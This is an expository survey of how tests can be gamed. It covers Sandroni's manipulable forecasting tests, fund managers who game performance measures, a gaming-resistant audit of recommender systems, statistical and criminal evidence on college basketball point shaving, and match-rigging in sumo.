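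*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) defines a test as any rule that passes or fails a forecaster based on the forecasts and the outcomes. If a test passes forecasters who announce the true probabilities, a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass it on every possible sequence of outcomes.

A small version of the test covers two days, which allow four sequences of rain and dry weather. The forecaster announces a theory, meaning a probability for each sequence, and the auditor fails him if the sequence he rated least likely occurs. She breaks ties using an order announced beforehand. The least likely sequence has a probability of at most 25 percent, so a true expert passes at least 75 percent of the time. An ignorant forecaster can pass with a probability of 75 percent, whatever the weather, by picking at random from four theories, each of which gives a different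 sequence 10 percent and the other three 30 percent. He randomizes because if he always announced the same theory, he would be certain to fail on one sequence.

The general proof finds such a lottery for any test of this kind:

1. Fix the number of days and the test. Assume that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Here ε is the rate of false alarms, say 5 percent.
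2. Imagine a game in which Nature chooses how to generate the weather and an ignorant forecaster chooses a theory. His payoff is his probability of passing.
3. If he knew Nature's choice, he would announce it and pass with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This remains true if Nature randomises between several ways of generating the weather, because the mixture also assigns a probability to every sequence, and he could announce those probabilities.
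4. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for finite games between two players, now applies. If a player has a good enough reply to every random strategy of his opponent, then he also has one random strategy that does as well against all of them. Sandroni uses a later extension of the theorem by Ky Fan.
5. Nature could have chosen any fixed sequence of rain and dry days. The forecaster's lottery therefore passes with a probability of about 1 − ε on every sequence.

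The fourth step would normally be a fallacy, since there can be a good reply to each opponent without any single reply being good against all of them. The theorem makes the step valid because the forecaster can randomise.

The auditor's test therefore has almost no power against a strategic forecaster. If she accepts a 5 percent risk of failing a true expert, she may catch an ignorant forecaster only about 5 percent of the time. More data will not help, because he can prepare a new lottery for any number of days she chooses.

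The argument assumes that the forecaster knows the test, or at least how the auditor will choose it, and that he is free to randomise. It also assumes that the weather does not react to his draw, and that the auditor must accept a true expert under any conceivable weather, including weather nobody could predict. The proof shows only that a suitable lottery exists. Foster's rule is easy to apply, but for other tests the lottery could be much harder to find.

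Sandroni also assumed that the auditor sees only the forecasts actually made, not those the forecaster would have made had the weather been different. Shmaya proved that practically every test of this type can be manipulated, even with unlimited data. In *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) found that any test that ignorant forecasters cannot pass must use predictions that depend on data not yet observed.

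An auditor could demand the complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history. For ten days of rain or no rain, that means 1,023 forecasts, and for thirty days, more than a billion. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) show in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that an ignorant forecaster can still delay rejection for as many periods as he likes, whatever test she uses, as long as it rarely rejects a true theory.

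### Ways out, and what they cost

An auditor can do better if she no longer promises to accept every theory that could be true. Suppose she allows only two theories, and the data will clearly favour one of them. A guesser then has to pick one, and if true experts fail 5 percent of the time, he cannot guarantee more than a 52.5 percent chance of passing.

Olszewski and Sandroni also describe a much wider set of permitted theories, excluding only those whose forecasts stay close to 50 percent too often. The auditor passes a permitted theory if it gave the observed weather a probability many times higher than a coin toss would have.

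An invented example shows how well this can work. Every forecast must be at most 20 percent or at least 80 percent, and the theory must make the observed 100 days of weather at least 20 times as likely as a coin toss does. A forecaster who always says 20 or 80 percent then has to be on the right side on at least 69 days. A true expert expects to be right on 80 and passes more than 99 percent of the time. If the weather is a coin toss, a guesser who makes the same kind of forecasts passes about once in 10,000 attempts, and no permitted theory gives him more than a 5 percent chance. Because he fails so often on average over all sequences, he is almost certain to fail on at least one of them, so he can no longer guarantee a pass.

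This requires the auditor to reject an honest expert who says that the weather is unpredictable, even when he is right. The ignorant forecaster can also still pass by luck, for example if he predicts rain every day and it rains every day.

An auditor might admit only exchangeable theories, in which the order of rainy and dry days does not matter. Mixtures of exchangeable theories are also exchangeable, so the minimax argument still works and a guesser can delay rejection for any fixed period. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) constructs a test that the guesser cannot manipulate, but it has no fixed deadline for reaching a verdict.

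Another approach is to compare two experts. Olszewski and Sandroni cite work on this by Al-Najjar and Weinstein and by Feinberg and Stewart, both from 2008. The basic tool is a likelihood ratio, as in the comparison with a coin toss. Suppose that on ten days one forecaster says 80 percent and his rival 20 percent, and that it rains on eight of them. Each rainy day multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by four and each dry day divides them by four, so the weather was 4⁶, or 4,096, times as likely under the first set of forecasts as under the second. An ignorant forecaster can no longer satisfy the auditor just by avoiding absurd results, because his forecasts must do about as well as those of someone who may know the truth.

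But this works only if one of the two is informed. If both are guessing and the weather is a coin toss, one of them will be right on at least seven of the ten days about 34 percent of the time, which gives a ratio of 256 or more in his favour. The comparison only identifies the better record, so the auditor needs another reason to believe that either of them is an expert.

Unlimited data also make it possible, in principle, to design a test that a strategic forecaster cannot be sure of passing. Dekel and Feinberg showed in 2006 that such tests exist, and Olszewski and Sandroni constructed one in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). The forecaster will fail it on some infinite sequences however he randomises, and in one mathematical sense on most of them. The auditor needs his complete theory at the start, and she cannot say how long she will have to wait. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*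 shows that, for any given probability law for the weather, the forecaster can still arrange his lottery so that the sequences on which he is likely to fail have almost no chance of occurring under that law.

Finally, the auditor can keep the test secret. In a two-day example by Olszewski and Sandroni, the test has to pass true experts only 37.5 percent of the time. A guesser who knows the test can pass almost that often. But for any lottery over forecasts that he chooses without knowing the test, some test holds his chance of passing to 25 percent or less. Drawing the test at random from a published list does not help, because he can prepare for the whole list. Secrecy is also hard to maintain if the auditor reuses the test, and outsiders cannot check whether a secret test was fair.

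### Fund managers without skill

Investors face a similar problem when they judge a fund by its past returns. Suppose a safe investment earns 4 percent a year. A manager with no skill uses it to back a gamble that returns 9.5 percent in most years but has a 5 percent chance each year of losing everything. On average, investors do no better than with the safe investment, because 0.95 × 1.095 is about 1.04. Yet after ten years, about 60 percent of such managers will have beaten the safe investment every year. It would take 59 years for 95 percent of them to fail.

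Meanwhile, a manager who keeps a fifth of all profits above the safe rate collects about $1.1 million in fees in each good year on a $100 million fund. The fair gamble only matches the safe investment before fees, so his investors do worse on average than if they had chosen the safe investment.

The Sharpe ratio, the usual measure of performance, makes this manager look even better. It divides a fund's average return above the safe rate by the variability of its returns. A fund that earns exactly 9.5 percent every year has no variability, so its ratio is infinite until the year of the loss.

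A measure is manipulation-proof if a manager without information cannot expect to improve it by trading. One such measure scores each year by the logarithm of the fund's growth, which penalises large losses more than it rewards gains of the same size. Every fair gamble lowers the expected score, and a gamble that can lose everything lowers it without limit. The logarithm plays much the same role here as the Brier score does in forecasting.

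However, the measure removes only the *expected* benefit of the gamble. In a ten-year record without a loss, the gambler scores about 9.1 a year, while an honest manager who holds the safe investment scores 3.9. An investor who sees only the returns will still choose the gambler in 60 percent of cases, because no formula can account for a loss that has not yet happened. An auditor who sees the fund's contracts could recognise the gamble in the first year.

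### A safety audit that allows for gaming

An auditor of a safety rule may not need to know whether the other side is honest or competent if the auditor can set a firm upper limit on the harm. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, look for such a limit in audits of recommender systems, the software that chooses what online platforms show their users. Under British and European online-safety rules, regulators increasingly treat numerical measures of harmful content as evidence of compliance. A platform that knows the measure can lower its score by showing the same harmful material with a caption, thumbnail or wording that the detector rates as less harmful.

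Burnat and Davidson propose that the auditor first publish which versions count as the same content. The auditor's protocol has four parts: a list of changes to consider, such as new spellings or paraphrases; a checklist of features that must stay the same, such as the group an insult targets; a study to rate how confident people can be that two versions mean the same thing; and a minimum rating for accepting a pair. The auditor links every accepted pair, and all items connected by links form a *semantic class*. In one of their examples, four sentences from HateCheck, a public collection of test sentences for hate-speech detectors, form one class because each declares hatred of women with a different verb.

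A detector gives each item a score between 0 and 1. The audited score *M* is the average of these scores over everything the platform recommends. The platform passes if *M* does not exceed a limit that Burnat and Davidson call the audit budget. The true harm *H* is the share of recommendations that are harmful.

A platform can game the plain score if the detector scores two versions of the same harmful item differently. When the platform moves all its recommendations from the higher-scoring version to the lower-scoring one, *M* falls and *H* stays the same. Giving every item the highest score found anywhere in its class prevents this, because all versions then have the same score and the platform gains nothing by switching.

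The repaired score also puts a ceiling on harm. Let α be the lowest score that any harmful class receives after the repair. Every harmful recommendation then adds at least α to the total, so *M* is at least α × *H*, and therefore

*H* ≤ *M*/α.

The proof makes no assumption about what the platform wants or how it chooses its recommendations.

In Burnat and Davidson's main example, the platform can show four harmless items and three harmful ones, and each harmful item has an original and a reworded version. The detector gives the originals 0.95, 0.85 and 0.90 and the reworded versions 0.15, 0.10 and 0.12. The audit budget is 0.20. They compare the plain score with two repairs, one using the class average and the other the class maximum, and calculate what a platform that maximizes engagement would do under each.

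| Scoring method | Lowest score of a harmful item | Guaranteed ceiling on harm | Harmful share the platform would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version's own score | 0.10 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Class average | 0.475 | 0.421 | 14.6% |
| Class maximum | 0.85 | 0.235 | 7.4% |

With the plain score, the guarantee is 0.20/0.10 = 2.0, which is worthless because the harmful share cannot exceed 1. The platform can recommend only the reworded version of the first harmful item, score 0.15 and pass. With the class maximum, the guarantee is 0.20/0.85, so at most about 23.5 percent of recommendations can be harmful.

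Taking the average also stops the platform from gaining by switching versions, but it can lower the score of a class that contains a version known to be dangerous. Burnat and Davidson prove that the maximum is the smallest correction that avoids this, because a single score for the whole class that is never lower than any version's original score must be at least as high as the highest of them.

The repair lowers the platform's engagement from 0.820 to 0.672 on the example's scale. In 500 randomly generated catalogues, the platform's best strategy was to show only harmful content under the plain score, and an average of 11.6 percent harmful content under the repaired score. These catalogues favoured the repair, however, because every harmful class contained at least one version that the detector scored highly. If the detector scores every version of some harmful item at 0.05 or below, the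 ceiling rises to 0.20/0.05 = 4, and the repair guarantees nothing.

Much also depends on how the auditor draws the classes. In a smaller example, Burnat and Davidson raised the minimum rating for accepting a pair from 0.70 to 0.90. This separated the two versions of one harmful item, and α fell from 0.85 to 0.10. At a budget of 0.20, the ceiling would return to 2.0. But if the auditor accepts pairs too leniently, a chain of small changes may link a harmful item to a harmless one.

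Mistakes in the labels also weaken the guarantee. If each item has up to an 18 percent chance of carrying the wrong label and α is 0.90, the ceiling on expected harm rises from 0.222 to 0.402. The auditor needs an error rate that holds for every item, not just on average, because if she has mislabelled only one harmful item in a hundred as harmless, the platform can direct all its traffic to that item.

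Burnat and Davidson tested the method only on synthetic data. Even in an example with classes taken from HateCheck, they invented the detector's scores and the platform's gains. They have not tried their label-checking procedure in a real audit. They also assume that the protocol stays fixed and that the platform uses only versions already on the auditor's list, so the guarantee doesn't cover a platform that can write new paraphrases or lobby for a more convenient definition of a class.

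The calculation also depends on the auditor seeing what users see. A platform that recognised her test accounts could show them only harmless videos, much as Volkswagen's software cut emissions only in the laboratory. She would therefore also need recommendations recorded on ordinary users' devices.

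## Point shaving in basketball: the statistical tests and the criminal cases

A player on a strong team can shave points and still win. *A case study in sports law analytics* gives this as the reason to expect point shaving among favourites rather than underdogs. Wolfers (2006), in *Point Shaving*, looked for it in the results of 44,120 American college games from 1989 to 2005.

### Wolfers's test

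Sports Illustrated (2006) reported that favourites as a whole covered the spread 50.01 percent of the time, which showed no sign of point shaving. But teams favoured by 12 points or more covered only 48.37 percent of the time. They also narrowly missed the spread, for instance by winning by 11 when favoured by 12, far more often than weaker favourites did.

Wolfers's figures imply a sample of about 8,300 strong favourites, which covered the spread 48.37 percent of the time. Chance alone would produce so large a deviation from 50 percent only about three times in a thousand. Bookmakers could more easily produce it by setting biased spreads, and the cover rate is consistent with Levitt's account of that practice. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2006) explained that bookmakers may set inaccurate spreads for popular teams such as Duke to attract more bets on the underdog. But Wolfers presented data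 to show that inaccurate spreads could not explain the discrepancy in games with large favourites.

Wolfers's main test compared how often favourites won by less than the spread, *S*, with how often they won by between *S* and 2*S*. At a spread of 14, these are wins by 1 to 13 points and wins by 15 to 27. If honest margins are symmetrical around the spread, the two ranges are equally likely. A player who shaves points moves a game from the higher range to the lower one. According to the University of Illinois's summary, a team favoured by 14 points was about 6 percent more likely to win by under 14 than by over 14.

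This gap gives different estimates of corruption depending on what is counted. Each fix that changes the result of a bet moves one game from the upper band to the lower, which widens the gap by two games. If the gap is six percentage points, about 3 percent of strong favourites must therefore have missed the spread because of a fix. But a player who takes a bribe does not know whether his team would have covered without the fix. If it would have failed about half the time anyway, the share of strong favourites with a corrupt player is twice as large, or 6 percent.

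About a fifth of all games have a strong favourite, so 6 percent of those games is a little over 1 percent of all games, or roughly 500 games in 16 seasons. *Widespread corruption in sports gambling* (Borghesi, 2008) quotes both the 6 percent figure and the 1 percent figure, the latter of which Wolfers gave as a minimum.

Gregory points out that Wolfers described his estimates as "prima facie" evidence and acknowledged that a test with a firmer basis in theory would be better. The Daily Pennsylvanian reported that Rachel Newman-Baker, who was responsible for gambling matters at the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), admitted that point shaving does happen in college basketball.

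### What an accurate spread leaves to test

Suppose that bookmakers set the spread at the median of the favourite's margin *M*, whatever the players are up to. Half of all games then end below the spread and half above it. Leaving aside ties with the spread,

P(*M* < 0) + P(0 < *M* < *S*) = 1/2 = P(*S* < *M* < 2*S*) + P(*M* > 2*S*).

Rearranging the terms gives

P(0 < *M* < *S*) − P(*S* < *M* < 2*S*) = P(*M* > 2*S*) − P(*M* < 0).

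The gap that Wolfers measured equals the share of blowouts, in which the favourite wins by more than twice the spread, minus the share of games it loses outright. If favourites cover the spread *S* in half their games, lose 8 percent outright and win 12 percent by more than 2*S*, then 42 percent are wins that fail to cover and 38 percent are wins by between *S* and 2*S*. The gap is four points on either calculation.

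If the spread is accurate, the test therefore shows only whether blowouts are more common than defeats, which depends on the shape of the distribution of margins, and not whether favourites do worse than they should. Wolfers's strong favourites covered slightly less than half the time (48.37 percent covered and 51.63 percent did not), so his gap of six percentage points had two sources. The shortfall in the cover rate accounts for about 3.3 points, and an excess of blowouts over defeats accounts for the remaining 2.7.

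If bookmakers know about point shaving when they set the spread, much of the evidence for it can disappear, as an invented example shows. Suppose honest margins are normally distributed around 14 points with a standard deviation of 10.6, and 6 percent of favourites have a player who trims any winning margin above the spread to just below it. If bookmakers don't know about the fixing and set the spread at 14, the share of favourites that win by less than the spread is 5.4 percentage points higher than the share that win by between one and two times the spread. If they know the rate of fixing, they lower the spread to about 13.15, so that half of all favourites cover again, and the gap shrinks to 2.2 percentage points.

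The gap does not vanish, because the fixing leaves the number of defeats unchanged while the lower spread reduces the winning margin needed for a blowout from 29 points to 27. But an auditor who assumed that bookmakers did not know about the fixing would conclude from the smaller gap that 2.4 percent of strong favourites were corrupt, when the true figure is 6 percent. With as many games as Wolfers had, her chance of detecting any gap would fall from near certainty to about 60 percent. Even if she detected one, it would be evidence of fixing only if margins in honest games are symmetrical.

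### Honest teams that fail the test

Bernhardt and Heston looked for the same pattern in games where corruption was unlikely. Gamblers who have bribed a favourite's player bet on the underdog, and their money should push the spread down. A spread that rises before the game suggests that more money is being bet on the favourite. They separated 4,350 games in which the spread rose from 4,956 in which it did not, and found the same pattern in both groups. They also found it in games on which bookmakers offered no spread.

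The comparison would miss fixers who bet too little to move the spread. Games without a spread are harder to dismiss, because something other than bribery must produce the pattern there.

Wolfers's conclusion also seemed implausible. Most of the strong favourites were the best college teams, so the University of Illinois reported that, if he was right, either the very best teams were shaving points or a very high percentage of college players occasionally committed a crime. This is a reason to demand strong evidence of fixing, but it isn't evidence against it.

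In *Totals Markets as Evidence Against Widespread Point Shaving*, other economists used bets on the two teams' combined score. One difficulty with these bets is that a corrupt player can lower the total by missing shots or raise it by defending badly.

Professional basketball players earn too much to be bribed cheaply, so if strong favourites in the NBA show the same pattern as college teams, the innocent explanation becomes more plausible. Gibbs did find warning signs in NBA games with large spreads. But high pay does not rule out corruption. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a Philly ‘betfluencer’ wound up at the center* (2025) reports prosecutors' allegations that Terry Rozier of the Charlotte Hornets planned to fake an injury and leave a March 2023 game early, and that a gambler named Shane Hennen staked $61,000 on his underperformance and arranged for others to bet another $200,000. Those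 bets concerned one player's statistics, so the fix could have succeeded without affecting the spread.

### Gregory's simulated games

To find out what winning margins look like without point shaving, Gregory built a model in which teams want only to win. The teams alternate possessions. After the first five seconds of a possession, the attacking team gets one chance to shoot every second, with some probability of success and a value of two or three points. It must decide whether to take each chance or wait for a better one, and it loses the ball if it has not shot within 35 seconds.

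It should shoot if the chance is worth more, on average, than a reservation value *R*:

*R* = expected points from waiting + φ × expected seconds spent waiting.

Here φ is the value to the team, in points, of a second off the clock. Early in the game φ is close to zero, and the team tries to score as much as possible. Near the end, φ is positive for a team that leads and wants time to pass, and negative for a team that trails and wants to save time.

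Suppose a team expects to score 0.8 points if it passes up a shot and uses another six seconds. Early in the game, it takes any shot worth more than 0.8 points. Late in the game, if each second used is worth 0.05 points to the leader (φ = 0.05), the leader waits for a shot worth at least 1.1. If φ is −0.05 for the trailing team, it accepts a shot worth 0.5. Both teams then score fewer points per possession than they could, because the leader passes up shots worth more than 0.8 points and the trailing team takes shots worth less.

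Gregory estimated that stalling hurts a team less than hurrying does. Leading teams therefore change their play more than trailing teams do, so leads either shrink or grow more slowly than they would if both teams just tried to score. Stalling can hold back a very large lead only so much, so some blowouts remain. The favourite's margins bunch on the low side with a long tail of big wins, the shape Wolfers attributed to bribes. In a simpler version of the model, evenly matched teams produce symmetrical margins. This could explain why the pattern appears among strong favourites but not weak ones, a contrast that had looked incriminating.

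The estimates come from 320,064 possessions in the first halves of real games. Gregory left out second halves because corrupt players might already have distorted the way teams play near the end. He divided the games into six categories by spread and made separate estimates for favourites and underdogs. Where the spread exceeded 20 points, for example, favourites scored 0.93 points per possession and underdogs 0.65. He then calculated the best strategies for the second half and simulated that half.

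He applied Wolfers's test to the simulated games, and it indicated point shaving in the two categories with the largest spreads, 16 to 20 points and above 20, even though the simulation included no bribery. The implied rate of corruption was statistically indistinguishable from Wolfers's estimate.

The model does not let teams rest their stars or choose riskier tactics when they fall behind. Gregory argues that including such choices would, if anything, skew the margins further. If teams also care about the size of a win, perhaps because it helps them qualify for a tournament, the margins would be less skewed than the model predicts, and corruption could explain more of the skew in real games. Gregory concludes that the test greatly exaggerates point shaving, but does not claim that there is none.

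Stalling is predictable, so the betting market probably already allows for it. But a spread is a single number. Bookmakers can lower it until half of all favourites cover, and the margins will still be lopsided. The same is true of fixing that bookmakers know about. The margins are skewed in the same direction in both cases, so one cannot tell from the results alone whether a team is stalling or shaving points.

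### The games in the indictment

On 15 January 2026, federal prosecutors in Philadelphia unsealed charges against 26 people. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *26 People Charged in Alleged Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme*, a group of fixers bribed more than 39 players on more than 17 college teams, and the players fixed or tried to fix more than 29 games in the 2023–24 and 2024–25 seasons. The fixers had started with the Chinese professional league. They usually offered between $10,000 and $30,000 a game, and they looked for college players for whom that was a lot compared with what they could legally earn from endorsements.

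*Indictment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2026) describes 29 college games, giving the approximate spread, the result and, for most of them, the sums the fixers staked. These are prosecutors' allegations. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, and the law presumes the others innocent.

In all 29 games, the bribed players were on the underdog team. They were supposed to lose by more than the spread, in most cases only the first-half spread, which bookmakers offer separately. The fixers wanted a safety margin, so Jalen Smith, who recruited and paid many of the players, told Alabama State players to lose by "like 8" when the spread was six. In another game, the first-half spread was about seven, and he told a Robert Morris player to be 12 points behind at half-time.

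The published scores make it possible to calculate how well the fixes worked.

| What the fixers bet on | Games | Games in which their bets won | Favourite's average margin beyond the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half only | 16 | 13 | 7.6 points |
| Full game only | 11 | 7 | 3.1 points |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 points (first half), 4.0 points (full game) |

(In one full-game case the indictment gives a range of spreads from 10.5 to 15.5. The table uses the midpoint and counts the bets as lost, because most of them were.)

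The fixers won their bets in 21 of 29 games, or 72 percent. A bribed player controls only part of a game. In the first half against Kent State, three Buffalo players scored one point between them in 13 minutes, yet their team trailed by eight at halftime, within the 8.5-point spread. Two Fordham players tried to lose heavily to Duquesne, but Fordham won, partly because a teammate outside the scheme played superbly. A Coppin State player apologised to Smith afterwards and complained that the opponents were too bad to hold a lead.

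If a fix raises the chance of winning the bet from 50 to 72 percent, rather than to 100 percent, an auditor who looks at cover rates needs about five times as many games to detect the same number of fixes.

Once someone has identified the games, however, the manipulation is easy to see. Favourites in the 16 first-half cases beat the spread by 7.6 points on average, about four times the standard error. That is close to the eight points in the earlier worked example of a test that uses outside records. The prosecutors included failed attempts, but they chose which games to describe and may have preferred those with clear results, so the true average could be lower.

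Without the list, the same games would not stand out from the others. Berkowitz and colleagues' data contain about 3,500 games a season. Over two such seasons, a shift of 7.6 points in each of 16 games would raise the favourites' average first-half result by less than 0.02 points. In the 13 games with full-game bets, favourites covered the spread eight times, compared with the six or seven expected by chance.

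The indictment also gives scores for 12 games in which a first-half fix succeeded. The bribed teams trailed by 16 points on average at half-time and then outscored their opponents by about four in the second half. The prosecutors present this as a sign that the players had stopped holding back. On its own it would be weak evidence, because some recovery was likely after such a bad first half, and Gregory's model predicts that a team with a big lead will slow down.

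Messages make the inference much stronger. In DePaul's game against Georgetown, Jalen Terry scored no points before half-time and 16 after. Around half-time, Smith texted one of Terry's teammates to praise Terry for having "perfected" his job.

### What the cases mean for the earlier dispute

Under Wolfers's test, these fixes would have gone unnoticed or even made the games look more honest. An underdog that shaves points turns a narrow win for the favourite into a comfortable one. That moves a game from the lower band to the upper, which narrows the gap that he took as a sign of corruption. Most of the games also fall outside his group of strong favourites. Of the 13 that the fixers bet on for the full game, only four clearly had a spread of 12 points or more. Wolfers tested final scores, but in 16 games the fix ended at half-time.

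*Failing to Cover* had allowed for corruption by both favourites and underdogs. Its two peaks are consistent with favourites winning by too little and underdogs losing by too much. The indictment supports the idea that underdogs shave points, but its twenty-nine games cannot explain the peaks. They were played years after the games in that study, and they make up only about 0.4 percent of two seasons, far too few to produce a visible peak.

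The indictment also cannot settle whether 6 percent of strong favourites shaved points between 1989 and 2005, as Wolfers estimated. It concerns one ring nearly two decades later, when legal betting had spread and players could earn money from endorsements. The low total neither refutes nor confirms his estimate, because prosecutors count only the fixes they can find and the bribed players were all on underdogs.

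The cases weaken the assumption that favourites are the natural target. Sports Illustrated's *20 college basketball players indicted in federal point shaving case* reports that the fixers mainly approached players on losing teams at lower-level programmes. These players had less legal income to protect, and nobody is surprised when a weak team loses heavily. Betting on the first half also gave these players some of the advantage that favourites were supposed to have, because they could take the money and still try to win the game. In one allegedly fixed game, Eastern Michigan trailed Wright State by 11 points at half-time and won 86 to 82. The objection to Wolfers was therefore wrong to suppose that point shaving requires the best teams to be corrupt, but it still applies to his claim about strong favourites.

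Bernhardt and Heston treated a rising spread as a sign that fixing was unlikely, which is reasonable if the suspects are the favourite's players. But gamblers who have bribed the underdog's players bet on the favourite, and their bets push the spread up. Games with rising spreads are therefore a poor sample of honest basketball in general. They are still a fair check on Wolfers, because fixing by underdogs cannot produce the narrow wins he observed.

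Gregory relied on first halves because he thought them free of corruption, but that is where the ring mainly worked. A few fixed games would hardly have changed estimates based on hundreds of thousands of possessions. But anyone who repeats his study on recent seasons could remove the games named in the indictment and check whether the results hold.

### What exposed the scheme

Neither the indictment in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania nor the Justice Department's announcement explains what first alerted investigators. The announcement mentions a two-year FBI investigation. The evidence in the indictment consists largely of text messages, photographs of cash and betting slips, and records of particular bets. The fixers discussed which teams to bet on, complained about losses and arranged deliveries of money. Some knew the risk of texting. Smith told one player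 in March 2024 that they needed to "clean up how we text", but he continued to text players about fixing games until at least December.

Witnesses probably helped the investigation. Sports Illustrated's *Two Former Players Strike Plea Deals in College Basketball Game-Fixing Scandal* reports that Elijah Gray of Fordham pleaded guilty and Micawber Etienne of DePaul reached a plea agreement in December 2025, weeks before the indictment. In a related NBA case, observers widely expect defendants who reach such agreements to testify against others. Prosecutors had charged Antonio Blakeney, a former NBA player and alleged fixer, in October 2024. Six of the 29 games took place after that, so investigators knew about part of the scheme while it was still running.

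The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the authorities arrested Hennen in January 2025 over bets on the NBA player Jontay Porter. The last game in the indictment was played that same month. The timing suggests that one investigation may have contributed to the other, but it doesn't establish which came first.

Bookmakers could become wary of the scheme without understanding it. When Smith tried to stake $50,000 against Alabama State, a Kentucky casino refused and let him stake $860. A man who placed bets for the fixers complained that a bookmaker would accept only $12,000 on Butler. Such limits protect bookmakers from losing to bettors who seem to know too much, but they do not show whether a bettor has bribed a player or is good at forecasting. A bookmaker who turns away a bet also need not tell anyone else.

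Other bookmakers accepted far more. ESPN's *Inside six college basketball games the feds say were fixed* (2026) counts at least $3.6 million in bets on the college games. The fixers bet the most on the first halves of two games, putting $458,000 on Towson against North Carolina A&T and $424,000 on Kent State against Buffalo. They divided their bets among many bookmakers and used other people to place them, so each bookmaker saw only part of the total. A monitor with every bookmaker's records could have compared the total with the usual betting on similar games, as *Integrity at Stake* does for Italian football.

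Large bets can also leave a trace by moving the spread. U.S. Integrity issued its alert about the Temple game after an unusual movement in the spread in March 2024, at the height of this scheme, although Temple is not among the teams in the indictment. The clearest possible example in the indictment is Northwestern State's game against Texas A&M–Corpus Christi. The fixers bet about $231,000 on Corpus Christi at spreads between 10.5 and 15.5 points. It won by 11, which covered only the lowest spread, so most of the bets lost. The fixers' own bets may have pushed up the spread, which would have cost them their profit and left a record for investigators. But the indictment does not give the order of the bets, and different bookmakers may simply have offered different spreads.

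None of these signals kept the players off the court. *Many college players among dozens charged in point-shaving plot* (Purdum, 2026) reports that four of the accused had played for their current teams in the week before the announcement.

Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison. KSL's *Fixer in lucrative NCAA basketball betting scheme sentenced to 6 years* reports that he must also repay $1.1 million, the amount prosecutors say gambling platforms lost. Hennen has also pleaded guilty and is scheduled to be sentenced in Philadelphia in February 2027, according to Field Level Media. Some players have received much shorter terms. Isaiah Adams of Buffalo must serve six months and forfeit $17,500, according to WKBW's *Former University at Buffalo basketball player sentenced to prison for taking bribes*. Dyquavion Short of New Orleans received one day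 in prison and two years of supervised release, according to Tupikova's *Dyquavion Short Sentenced in NCAA Point-Shaving Case* (November 2026).

The guilty pleas also provide a set of games that participants admit they fixed or tried to fix, which Wolfers and his critics lacked. A monitoring company could check how many of these games it flagged at the time, and how many honest games it also flagged.

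## Sumo, school tests, company earnings, bank risk models and car emissions

Bookmakers move a point spread as they learn more about a game, but many other thresholds are fixed by rule or convention, and everyone knows where they are. People who would fall just short have a reason to cheat, and results may pile up on the favourable side. Economists call this *bunching*.

Duggan and Levitt recount an early example in *Winning Isn't Everything* (2002). The French Imperial army did not conscript men shorter than 1.57 metres. In 1846 the statistician Adolphe Quetelet showed that conscripts' heights followed a normal curve, except that too few men measured between 1.57 and 1.597 metres and too many measured less than 1.57. Some men just above the minimum had apparently avoided service by having a lower height recorded.

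Quetelet could safely assume that heights have no natural gap at 1.57 metres. But in sport, schools and business, honest people may also respond to a threshold, for instance by working harder to reach it. An investigator who finds results bunched around a threshold in these fields needs another comparison to tell honest effort from cheating.

### Sumo

In professional sumo, nearly 70 wrestlers in the top divisions each fight 15 bouts in a tournament. Those who win at least eight rise in the official ranking, and the rest fall. Duggan and Levitt calculated that the eighth win is worth about 11 places, while any other win is worth about three. Each place is worth roughly $3,000 a year, so a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses has about $33,000 at stake on the last day. An opponent who already has eight wins stands to lose only about $10,000, so both could gain from a deal to fix the bout.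 The sumo association's officials denied that such deals took place and blamed the allegations on disgraced former wrestlers.

Duggan and Levitt examined more than 32,000 bouts from January 1989 to January 2000. If all wrestlers were equally good and every bout honest, 19.6 percent of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. Instead, 12.2 percent finished with seven and 26.0 percent with eight. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. If they would have won half of these bouts anyway, fixing a bout would change the result only half the time, so about half of the bouts would have to be fixed to explain the whole excess. The excess was about 15 points on the day before and 5 points three days before the end.

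Wrestlers might win more often when they need an eighth win because they try harder, without any rigging. To test this, Duggan and Levitt looked at the next bout between the same two wrestlers. Those who had won when they needed the eighth win had a win rate about 10 percentage points lower in that next bout than in their other bouts against the same opponent. One meeting later, their results were back to normal. Wrestlers who had needed the win but lost showed no such dip.

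One would expect this if the winner owed his opponent a favour. Effort does not explain it well, because a wrestler who had exhausted himself should do worse afterwards whether he had won or lost. The favours made up for only about two-thirds of the extra wins, which Duggan and Levitt considered too little to be the whole compensation. There were rumours in sumo of cash payments, but Duggan and Levitt had no evidence of them.

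They also found that the advantage of wrestlers who needed the win disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was reporting allegations of fixing, which made cheating riskier. Three tournaments are a small sample, but an honest wrestler has no obvious reason to try less hard when journalists are watching. The advantage also disappeared when the opponent was competing for a prize, but this is weaker evidence of fixing because an honest opponent would also try harder for a prize.

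Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the supposedly corrupt wrestlers met, the one who needed the win did 26 percentage points better than usual. Duggan and Levitt found no significant advantage when either man was on the honest list. The lists support their conclusion only if the two insiders relied on what they had seen and heard, rather than on the published results, which an investigator would already have.

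Better evidence came in February 2011, when text messages that police had seized in an illegal betting investigation proved that some wrestlers had fixed bouts. In *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, Hori and Iwamoto analyzed about 390,000 matches from 1988 to 2012. They reproduced the earlier pattern, found it less than half as strong between March 2000 and January 2011, and could no longer detect it after the scandal. The wrestlers the association punished had, on average, shown more signs of fixing than the others, though Hori and Iwamoto do not conclude that the others were honest.

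The period after the scandal contains only eight tournaments, compared with 67 in Duggan and Levitt's data. A rough calculation from their margins of error suggests that data from eight tournaments would almost certainly reveal a 25-point advantage on the last day but would miss a 10-point one more than half the time. Hori and Iwamoto also acknowledge that wrestlers may have become better at hiding their deals.

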